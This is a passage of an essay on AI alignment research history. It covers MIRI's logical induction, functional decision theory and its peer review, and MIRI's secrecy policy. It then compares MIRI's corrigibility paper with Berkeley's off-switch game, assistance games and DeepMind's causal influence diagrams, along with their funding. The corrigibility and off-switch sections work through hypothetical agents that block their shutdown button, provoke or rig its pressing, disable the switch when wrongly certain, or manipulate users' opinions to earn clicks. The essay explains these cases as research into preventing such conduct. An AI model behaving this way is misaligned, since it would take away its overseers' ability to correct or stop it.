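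Soares attributed most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and the advisors' to two disagreements. He expected more difficulty than they did in aligning a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and he thought basic research could more easily change which kind of transformative AI came first. On the second point, events over the past ten years have supported the advisors' view. The first, about the need for theory, remains unresolved because nobody has yet shown how to align a system much more capable than people, with or without such an understanding. Soares and the advisors agreed that people would probably not understand early systems in depth, and he regarded this as the danger.

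MIRI has since changed its message, and a banner above even its 2017 grant announcement now urges readers not to accept the creation of superintelligence. MIRI would have less need to campaign against building such systems if it expected its theory to be ready in time, but the banner alone is not enough to tell whether its researchers lost confidence in the mathematics or only in the time available to finish it.

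## MIRI's formalisms in academic journals and conferences

MIRI put two of its invented formalisms, logical induction and functional decision theory, through peer review, although its donors did not require it to publish in academic venues. Functional decision theory is an account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices. The successive versions of the papers, one referee's published report and MIRI's explanations give a fair idea of what publication required, and of why MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private.

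### Logical induction in two lengths

The full version of the 2016 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues has more than 120 pages, nearly 50 of them appendices. It offers a new way to meet requirements for reasoning about unproved mathematics, most of which academics had already proposed. One requirement is calibration, which means that about 30 per cent of the claims a reasoner rates as 30 per cent likely should turn out to be true. Several others go back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. The shorter version of the paper lists twelve requirements. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their reasoner to meet only two of them, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders cannot exploit it, and the other ten follow as theorems.

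A logical inductor's probabilities are prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is a series of strategies, one per day, each of which turns that day's prices into orders to buy and sell. On any given day, the trader's holdings have a possible value for each assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with what a theorem prover has established so far. The trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

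Under the criterion, the price of each sentence must eventually settle. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents for ever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents each time with never more than 40 cents at stake. Its profits would grow without bound, which the criterion forbids. The full proof is more delicate, but many of the other theorems rest on the same idea, that some trader can make money from any persistent fault in the prices.

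The conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, has the same five authors and the same criterion, but it omits the proofs for lack of space and refers readers to the long paper. Its new title uses a philosophers' term, "logical non-omniscience", for the fact that real reasoners do not know everything that follows from their beliefs. Academic publication thus changed the length and vocabulary but not the mathematics. Peer review was also a weaker check than the term suggests, because the proofs were in a separate and much longer manuscript that the referees may not have read.

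The reader who mattered most to MIRI's finances was the unnamed machine learning researcher whose praise helped bring in the 2017 grant. Practitioners did not take up logical induction, at least in its first two years. Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that machine learning researchers were not using logical induction or functional decision theory, and were not supposed to. A few years earlier, nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and by then somebody had, a kind of progress he called "deconfusion". By that standard, a lack of applications does not count against logical induction, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a given paper has made anyone less confused.

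### Papers written for academics

In October 2016, shortly after Open Philanthropy's critical review, someone asked during a public online Q&A with MIRI whether logical induction would appear at a conference. Rob Bensinger, of MIRI's staff, replied that MIRI was submitting it to journals. MIRI also wanted more papers in leading venues such as the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, which had accepted two papers by MIRI researchers and associates that year. But he thought the advantage of a non-profit was its freedom to do work that didn't fit companies' need for profit or academics' need to publish, and that if MIRI recreated the pressure to publish, it might as well move to a university.

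Bensinger distinguished work useful for alignment from work useful for building relations with academics. Logical induction was both. He considered Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors* useful research with little value for outreach, and MIRI had not yet decided whether to revise it for publication. Of the papers MIRI had sent Open Philanthropy, it had written only *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* with academic publication and outreach in mind. That paper addresses a puzzle from game theory. Players who learn about one another by Bayesian reasoning must start with beliefs that give some probability to the strategies the others actually use, and it is difficult to find a set of strategies for which this works.

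Open Philanthropy did not review this paper because it did not meet the foundation's other criteria. Soares later said that if he had been choosing for technical impressiveness, he might have picked it and a paper by Andrew Critch over two of those the reviewers read. A sceptic in the discussion found this baffling, since technical quality was the obvious thing for a funder to examine. Soares answered that the choice was narrow because MIRI had released only ten papers on its research agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. The omission probably made MIRI look somewhat weaker by academic standards than it was, but including the paper would not have resolved the foundation's doubts about the research's relevance.

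Writing for academics also had a drawback. In 2018 Soares complained that AI had no venue for results of the form "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y". Such a Y usually sounds obvious once stated. He apologised that all the papers he had written for academic publication did a poor job of explaining his original confusion. If he was right, MIRI had been leaving out the explanation a referee needed to see why the results mattered.

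### Functional decision theory

MIRI's work on decision theory spent years outside academic journals, partly by choice. An earlier version, timeless decision theory, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. In an old online thread, *Has EY ever constructed AI of any form*, a participant who appears to be Yudkowsky said he was writing a book instead of a paper on the theory because the book had higher priority. A critic in the thread called the theory "vaporware", and philosophers did not yet have a paper to respond to.

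Functional decision theory starts from Newcomb's problem. You may take both a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, or only the opaque box. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

The three main theories all calculate an expected value for each action a, by adding up the value V(a, s) of the result in each possible state of the world s, weighted by a probability. They differ over which probability to use:

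| Theory | Weight on each state s |
|---|---|
| Evidential | The probability of s given the news that you do a |
| Causal | The probability of s on the supposition that you do a |
| Functional | The probability of s on the supposition that your decision procedure outputs a |

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Nothing you do now can change what is in the opaque box, so if the chance that it holds the million is q, taking it alone is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is always worth $1,000 more. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because the prediction and the choice depend on the same procedure. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, a procedure that outputs "one box" has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and one that outputs "both" has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

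MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarises the rule as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". This matters more for software than for people, because a program may have many copies, and others may be able to read its code and predict what it will do.

Evidential decision theory gives the same answer here, but it treats the choice only as evidence of what the box contains. It disagrees with functional decision theory in another standard case, where a brain lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential reasoner abstains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, while a functional reasoner smokes because no decision procedure can affect a lesion that was there from birth.

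### A rejection

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the theory in a long paper, *Functional Decision Theory*, and submitted it to a philosophy journal. Wolfgang Schwarz, one of the referees, published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) without naming the journal. The paper had already been through one round of revision, and Schwarz recommended another major one, but the editors rejected the paper.

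Schwarz thought functional decision theory was wrong, but he said this was not why he had declined to recommend publication, since he is rarely convinced by the journal papers he reads. He objected to the theory's advice in cases where the agent can already see the facts. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the theory recommends leaving the $1,000 behind even when the agent can see the million. It also recommends refusing to pay a blackmailer $1, even if that single payment would prevent ruin, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz called this advice insane, since the agent is already being blackmailed.

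Yudkowsky and Soares replied to such objections that agents who follow their theory tend to end up richer. With transparent boxes and a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, people who always take one box average $990,000 and people who always take both average $11,000, as in the original problem. But if two people see the same boxes with the same contents, the one who takes both leaves with $1,000 more. Schwarz granted that selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with functional decision theory, but he preferred to compare theories across decision problems regardless of how the agent came to face them. He added that someone who wanted to build an agent that resists blackmail could keep causal decision theory and give the agent a sense of pride.

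He also described a case in which following the theory makes people miserable. A man knows that having children would ruin his life, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory ruled out having children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, even miserably, so under the theory he should have children.

The referee's report concentrated on the paper's arguments and scholarship. Its most serious complaint was that the paper did not explain how to reason from impossible suppositions, which philosophers call counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares had acknowledged this gap. The theory needs such an explanation because a decision procedure is a mathematical function, so to evaluate an option it will not choose, one has to suppose that the function gives an output it does not give. That is a mathematical falsehood, and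 in ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood.

Schwarz found that the paper wavered between two definitions of the theory. It claimed that a standard theorem supporting causal decision theory could easily be adapted to the new theory, which he doubted. It also did not mention earlier proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier that closely resembled the theory. He thought a few more rounds of major revision could probably have made the paper publishable. In his view, the editors had rejected it mainly because the presentation was not clear or accurate enough, not because its authors were outsiders. He also noted that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5 per cent of submissions.

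Under Schwarz's post, one defender of functional decision theory argued that if the predictor is perfect, his cases are contradictory, because nobody blackmails a person who is certain to refuse. If the predictor is fallible, the cases are possible but rare, so the theory still does better on average. Schwarz answered that he had meant fallible predictors all along and had already conceded the point about averages. Another defender suggested that the person facing the blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of the real one, who would lose nothing by refusing, but Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real.

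*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* went through his claims one by one but set aside his list of unclear passages in the paper as irrelevant, although those passages were a large part of his reason for not recommending publication. The theory's defenders were arguing about whether it was true, which was never the main obstacle to publication.

### An acceptance

A second paper on the same theory did better. MIRI announced it in March 2017 (*New paper*, 2017). It was by Soares and Ben Levinstein, a decision theorist with posts at Rutgers and the University of Illinois, and they took it to the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle that May. In November 2019 MIRI reported that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a revised version. The journal printed it in May 2020, a little over three years after the announcement, with Levinstein as first author.

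The paper takes its title from a puzzle that decision theorists already knew. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow, at a place already written in a reliable book. The man can stay home or spend the night fleeing to Aleppo. Causal decision theory gives unstable advice, because the surer he is that he will stay, the better fleeing looks. Functional decision theory recommends staying, because the book will probably match whatever his decision procedure outputs and he would only lose a night's sleep by fleeing.

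Soares and Levinstein (2017) claimed in the workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the two established theories faced "fatal counterexamples". Levinstein and Soares (2020) dropped the word "fatal" in the abstract of the journal version. Both versions offer new counterexamples, which a referee could value without believing in the replacement theory.

The two papers shared an author and a theory. Alexander Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that Levinstein and Soares, like Yudkowsky and Soares, admitted that they had no satisfactory account of counterpossibles. A respected journal was therefore willing to publish an invented formalism that lacked a central part and was co-written by a MIRI employee. Levinstein's training probably helped, but it is impossible to tell how much from two decisions by different editors on papers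 with different arguments.

Kocurek, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, prefers causal decision theory, but he tried to repair its rival. He thinks the gap matters only if an agent is certain which function it uses. Most people aren't, so they can ask what would happen if their procedure, whatever it is, gave a different answer, without supposing anything impossible. Schwarz had suggested something similar. An AI system with access to its own code might be certain, but Kocurek argued that existing accounts of counterpossibles make the problem solvable even then. He left open which account works best. Publication can attract this kind of technical help from outsiders.

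Academic decision theorists have been slow to engage with MIRI's functional decision theory. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill observed that many people in the online rationalist community took the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not and had hardly discussed it in public. He criticized the theory too, but described his decision to write about it as a mark of respect.

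### Private by default

In November 2018, between the rejection and the acceptance, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. He was writing mainly about a programme that MIRI had begun in 2017 alongside agent foundations. Its researchers wanted to make AI systems easier to understand and direct by finding new foundations for optimisation, the automated search for good solutions that underlies machine learning. They tested their ideas in software, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with logicians. MIRI was still inventing its formalisms, but it now had work for engineers as well as for what Soares called "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician".

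Soares wanted faster progress, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time. He also feared that some insights would help people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. He compared harmless insights to interval arithmetic, in which a computer tracks upper and lower bounds through each step of a calculation, which guarantees the accuracy of the result but doesn't make anything faster. Other insights might resemble probability theory, which was central to developing machine learning. He did not think researchers could reliably tell in advance which kind they had found.

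This worry affected MIRI before the policy existed. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Researchers told Soares that they held back from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and thought more freely at retreats where everyone agreed to keep discussions private.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would get less scientific feedback, find it harder to recruit and collaborate, and give donors less to judge it by. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. He wrote that it now seemed workable partly because MIRI no longer saw outreach as its strength and partly because funding was less of a constraint. This is unusually direct testimony that money changed how a group of theorists worked. The money let MIRI start new lines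 of research and made it less dependent on showing results to outsiders, but it did not draw MIRI towards borrowed mathematics. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, increased its support in 2019 and 2020, so the policy evidently did not put it off.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as cautiously welcoming the experiment, which he thought would at least produce evidence about the effects of secrecy. In its charter, OpenAI also predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

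Critics objected that the policy removed outside checking. For example, Soares reported in his announcement that while working on the new programme he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, which concerns how a program can trust a successor that reasons as it does. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually". Without one, outsiders had little way to check the result. One supporter later cited it as a sign of progress, admitted that no paper had appeared, and said they trusted Soares to be telling the truth. Another participant in these discussions accepted that people should judge MIRI only on its public output, but thought it wrong to disqualify an organisation merely because some of its work was private.

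Soares compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell distilled them into equations. The comparison weakens his argument, because by his own account Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday. Soares acknowledged that the policy would hamper outside researchers who cared about the same problems, and invited them to contact or join MIRI.

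### Unfamiliar style or weak results

Academics may have taken little interest in MIRI's formalisms because they came from outsiders who wrote in an unfamiliar way, or because the results were not very good. In 2017, Dewey favoured the first explanation for MIRI's decision theory and the second for HRAD. His evidence for the decision theory included the philosophers' praise and the absence of good objections. Schwarz and MacAskill published their objections over the next two years, which weakened part of his case. The acceptance by *The Journal of Philosophy* strengthens another part, because it shows that specialists outside his circle also saw merit in the work.

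Schwarz's report criticizes the paper for poor knowledge of the literature and unclear definitions, faults that outsiders are especially likely to commit and that an academic co-author can correct. It also criticizes the lack of an account of counterpossibles, which is a weakness in the theory itself. A commenter on *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, a critical essay, thought the most notable thing about the report was that such a qualified philosopher had considered the paper potentially publishable.

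Dewey had a good argument against blaming style for how reviewers received the work that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016. The reviewers mostly described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately. He would have expected cruder and more uniformly dismissive reviews if they had been reacting to MIRI's manner or affiliation. Still, a reviewer can describe a theorem correctly without seeing why anyone would want it, especially if, as Soares admitted, the paper leaves the reason out.

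The sceptic who questioned MIRI's choice of papers in 2016 thought that poor research explained the reviews better than poor communication did. He bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be no more favourable, and lost when the 2017 grant arrived. The bet depended on the opinion of a funder that had found one impressive admirer of MIRI's work, so it did not settle whether the mathematics was good. Outsiders cannot assess the research that MIRI kept private after 2018. MIRI has since turned to policy and public outreach, as *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains.

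## Assistance games and influence diagrams as university and laboratory careers

Within two years of each other, MIRI and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley both wrote mathematical treatments of how to build a machine that lets people switch it off. A machine pursuing almost any goal has some reason to resist, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. MIRI's paper ended without a solution and appeared at a workshop. The Berkeley group turned its version into main-conference papers and part of a doctorate.

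### MIRI's shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They studied one small part of this, a shutdown button. In their model, an agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers supply a utility function N for the normal task, which may contain mistakes, and a function S that rewards shutting down. They want to combine N and S into a single function with five properties:

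- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It does not try to prevent the press.
- It does not try to cause the press.
- It builds other machines only if they obey the button too.
- Otherwise, it maximises N.

The obvious way to combine the two rewards is to use N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects 10 from the normal task and 2 from shutting down, and thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the button. Its expected reward is 6 if it leaves the button alone. If blocking the button reduces its reward by 1, it expects 9 from doing so, and it blocks the button. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the agent does best by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

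Soares and colleagues therefore examined utility indifference, a technique from their co-author Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If someone presses the button, the agent receives S plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

After a press, the agent's expected total is E[N | no press, a], where E is expected value. This is the same total it would have expected without a press. The agent still shuts down, because the correction does not depend on its final action. It will not give up any expected value to change the chance of a press.

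The same correction makes the agent careless about its ability to shut down. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery halt at a press of the button would take slightly longer, the agent leaves that feature out, because the correction compensates it for any harm this does to S.

Utility indifference can also lead the agent to press its own button. Suppose N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so E[N | no press] would be 10, and the correction would give the agent an expected 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. Soares and colleagues compared this to evidential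 decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the world, and thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix it. They found the fault with the machinery harder to repair, and knew of no function with all five properties.

They had also considered making the agent uncertain about its own utility function, but doubted that this would be enough. If programmers told a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it might try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Russell's group nevertheless based its approach on this kind of uncertainty.

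### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) with three professors there, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell. The paper assumes that the robot's goal is whatever the human values and that the robot does not know exactly what that is. A human who reaches for the off switch therefore gives the robot information about its goal.

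The robot can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the human decide. Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which value it has.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
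| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The robot does best by deferring, because a rational human stops only the bad action. In general, if the action's uncertain value is U, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U], the value of acting, or 0, the value of switching off. Decision theorists have long known that free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the same reasoning. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

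The result requires the human's decision to depend on the action's value. If the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.1 and the robot would act at once. Human judgement falls somewhere between random and perfect. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 − e, so it beats acting only if e is below 0.4. With these payoffs, the robot defers only to a person who makes fewer mistakes than it would, so a robot that is 95 per cent sure of its action would defer only to someone who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought a robot was sometimes right not to defer, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

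They also derived a formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of deferring = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to the action's worth. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. Designers cannot simply make the robot very unsure, because it would then be bad at choosing useful actions. In simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence warranted produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

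### Assistance games as a doctoral subject

The off-switch game is a simple case of an assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already defined. In an assistance game, a human and a robot act in a shared environment and both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person behaves optimally while the robot watches, but people who want to teach behave differently. Someone showing a robot how to make coffee might point out where the spare supplies are, even though this delays the coffee.

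Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave an example in which a person makes two items of stationery and a robot then makes many more. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the person, while one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples infers a strong preference for staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of both, worth 50. By making one of each, the person loses 0.02 in the demonstration but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes.

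When several cooperating players have private information, finding their best joint plan can take doubly exponential time. Assistance games are easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of one decision-maker who cannot see everything relevant, for which algorithms already existed. They also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions in each condition. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from those that collected the most reward.

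This combination suited a doctorate. The student could prove a theorem by connecting the new problem to a known one, test the idea in simulation, and end with an obvious next step. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* appeared in 2016 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and *The Off-Switch Game* in 2017 at IJCAI, a long-established general AI conference. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) took one such step by introducing a faster algorithm for larger games. In its cooking example, the person sometimes waits because picking up an ingredient would mislead the robot about the recipe. According to the paper, aligning machines in the real world, with its many continuous variables, was still far off. Hadfield-Menell completed his thesis in 2021 and became a professor at MIT.

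The Berkeley papers probably got into better venues more because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a positive result than because they borrowed their mathematics. *Corrigibility* also used borrowed mathematics, namely expected utility and conditional probability, and its proofs are short. MIRI had invented the problem but not a new formalism for it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares and colleagues presented a list of requirements and explained why one attempt to meet them failed, and workshops accept that kind of preliminary work. MIRI announced in October 2014 that the paper had been accepted by a workshop on AI and ethics, to be held with the 2015 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

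MIRI's problem eventually reached academic philosophy as well. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Goldstein and Robinson proposed giving an AI system shutdown as its only final goal. They compared the idea with MIRI's framework and defended it against the worry, raised by Soares and colleagues, that such a system would manipulate people into switching it off.

### What the off-switch game leaves out

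The game covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide whether to act. The game also doesn't address MIRI's fourth requirement, because the robot never builds another machine.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens if programmers make a mistake in the set of rewards the robot considers possible. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games. Suppose a programming error makes the robot in the example above certain that its action is good. It values acting at 1 and deferring at 1 − e, so even the smallest chance of human error leads it to bypass the switch. The human may be pressing the switch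 because the robot's model is wrong, but the robot cannot conclude this because its model excludes the possibility. Carey demonstrated failures of this kind in scenarios that also used partially observable decision processes, and noted the parallel with *Corrigibility*. The system that drugs people has a similar flaw, since it too is uncertain only within limits that its programmers got wrong.

Other researchers have reworked the game using standard tools from economics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's expressed preference as a signal from which the robot estimates utilities. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even uncertainty may not be enough. This is a practical warning about machine-learning models that output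 a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty. The result does not answer Carey's objection, because a robot can be uncertain and still leave the truth out of the possibilities it considers.

### Who paid for the work

Acknowledgements show which funders supported each of the main papers.

| Paper | Authors' affiliations | Acknowledged funding | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues, corrigibility | MIRI, Oxford | MIRI | AAAI workshop, 2015 |
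| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, assistance games | UC Berkeley | DARPA, Berkeley Deep Drive, CHAI, Future of Life Institute, National Science Foundation | NeurIPS, 2016 |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, off-switch game | UC Berkeley, OpenAI, International Computer Science Institute | CHAI and Open Philanthropy, Berkeley Deep Drive, Future of Life Institute, National Science Foundation | IJCAI, 2017 |
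| Everitt and colleagues, agent incentives | DeepMind, Oxford, Toronto, Vector Institute | Leverhulme Trust, Canada's science and engineering research council | AAAI, 2021 |

The Berkeley group could pay for alignment theory with money meant for other purposes, because inverse reinforcement learning is useful in robotics whether or not anyone fears advanced AI. DARPA's contribution came partly through a programme on simplifying complexity in scientific discovery, and Berkeley Deep Drive supports research on automated driving. The National Science Foundation also gave Hadfield-Menell a fellowship, which supports a student directly and so leaves more freedom than a post on a professor's project. MIRI had no comparable set of sponsors.

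The Future of Life Institute supported both routes in the same competition. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and it invited proposals for about $6 million of that. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because too many good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). The panel chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million.

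Russell won about $340,000 from FLI in this competition. According to FLI's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, his proposal centered on "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning". This describes assistance games about a year before the first paper on them, and at least a year before Open Philanthropy funded CHAI. The competition therefore did not lead Russell to adopt the formalism, but it helped pay for him and his students to develop it.

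MIRI's Benja Fallenstein, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, received $250,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests* lists better toy models of corrigible agents among its aims, along with foundations for agents that are part of their environment. Fallenstein compared this to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on the equation for a rocket's motion in ideal conditions, long before anyone could launch one into space. Another award funded a project on software for agents that reason about modifying themselves. The project aimed to interest specialists in automated proof.

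Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to know which directions would matter, and had hoped the competition would widen the range of approaches. Its staff judged that the panel had not unduly favoured mainstream academics or people already working on AI safety. The grant terms may have mattered more than the panel's preferences. Organisers told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and they capped overheads at 15 per cent. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was one reason deep learning was under-represented. Small grants limit researchers less when they need little besides time, whether they are adapting a formalism or inventing one.

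Individual judgement also influenced who got money. Dario Amodei, an advisor to the foundation, argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) records the staff's impression that these proposals would not have advanced without him. It also estimates that about eight of the 37 projects were below the funding cutoff before the foundation contributed, though some might still have been funded if the organisers had reduced other grants.

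By then the grants had supported 43 peer-reviewed papers, but the staff could not easily tell how many of the funded researchers had changed direction. The staff had become more worried that some proposals addressed AI safety in name only, while the researchers carried on with work they would have done anyway. They also thought eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism community who would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects without the competition.

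Researchers also influenced funders. Open Philanthropy reports that Russell urged the National Science Foundation to include wording similar to FLI's in one of its calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy's staff concluded that academics like him had more potential influence over government calls than the staff had expected. A theorist of his standing can help create funding opportunities for his own approach. MIRI's researchers were much less able to do this with a government agency.

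FLI's second round in 2018 was narrower. Krakovna said it focused on strategy and the safety of artificial general intelligence, after a first round on a diverse set of topics (Future of Life Institute, 2018). Open Philanthropy meanwhile began to support doctoral students directly. It lists Cassidy Laidlaw, whose advisers were Russell and Dragan, and Adam Gleave, another Berkeley student, among its 2022 fellows. Gleave tested learned reward functions and found strategies that made trained opponents fail.

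### From AIXI to influence diagrams

Tom Everitt changed formalism at about the time he moved from the Australian National University to DeepMind. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), at the university under Marcus Hutter, who had defined AIXI. Part of it studied when a powerful reinforcement learner would let people shut it down. Everitt and Hutter also co-wrote, with three others, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which recast the Berkeley game so that nature first draws the value of the robot's action. Economists often do this to analyse games in which one player knows more than another. In February 2019, Everitt and his DeepMind colleagues introduced causal influence diagrams in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*.

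A recommendation system that chooses posts to maximise clicks illustrates the method. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks:

posts → clicks

posts → user's opinions → clicks

The designers want the system to suit the user's interests but not to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, its expected utility depends on how its decision affects X. They proved that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility. The path from posts through opinions to clicks meets this condition, so the system may learn, for instance, to show posts that provoke strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict.

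To remove the incentive, the designers can reward the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user as they were at the start:

posts → predicted clicks

posts → user's opinions

Opinions may still change as a side effect, but the path to the reward no longer runs through them, so the system has no incentive to change them. This holds only if the prediction is about the original user. If the model's training data include the effects of earlier posts on opinions, the unwanted incentive can return.

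The "if and only if" means that no choice of numbers can create the incentive without a path, and that at least one choice does when there is a path, though perhaps not the numbers in the real system. The diagram also cannot show how strong an incentive is, and the analyst must already know which variables cause which. But the analyst can use it to draw conclusions about a system whose exact probabilities nobody knows. Everitt and colleagues gave this as a strength of the approach, and it is a plausible scientific reason to move on from AIXI, whose definition covers every computable environment and so does not single out the variables a designer is worried about.

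The timing is consistent with DeepMind having influenced Everitt's choice of formalism, but also with Everitt having found a more convenient way to answer the questions he was already asking. He was interested in shutdown before he took the job, and he had already borrowed from game theory while working with Hutter. The reasons given in the papers are technical, but researchers seldom explain their career decisions in papers, so this is only weak evidence that the job had no effect.

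Ryan Carey's case is a little clearer. He was already using a standard formalism when he critiqued assistance games as an assistant research fellow at MIRI. He later moved to Oxford and worked with Everitt on influence diagrams. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), which he wrote with Eric Langlois, Everitt and Shane Legg, corrected the 2019 definitions, which had overstated incentives by including events an agent could not bring about. The recommendation system, for example, might benefit if the user had started with different opinions, but it cannot change what those opinions were. Carey's preference for borrowed tools seems to have come before the Oxford post, though the post may have made it easier to act on.

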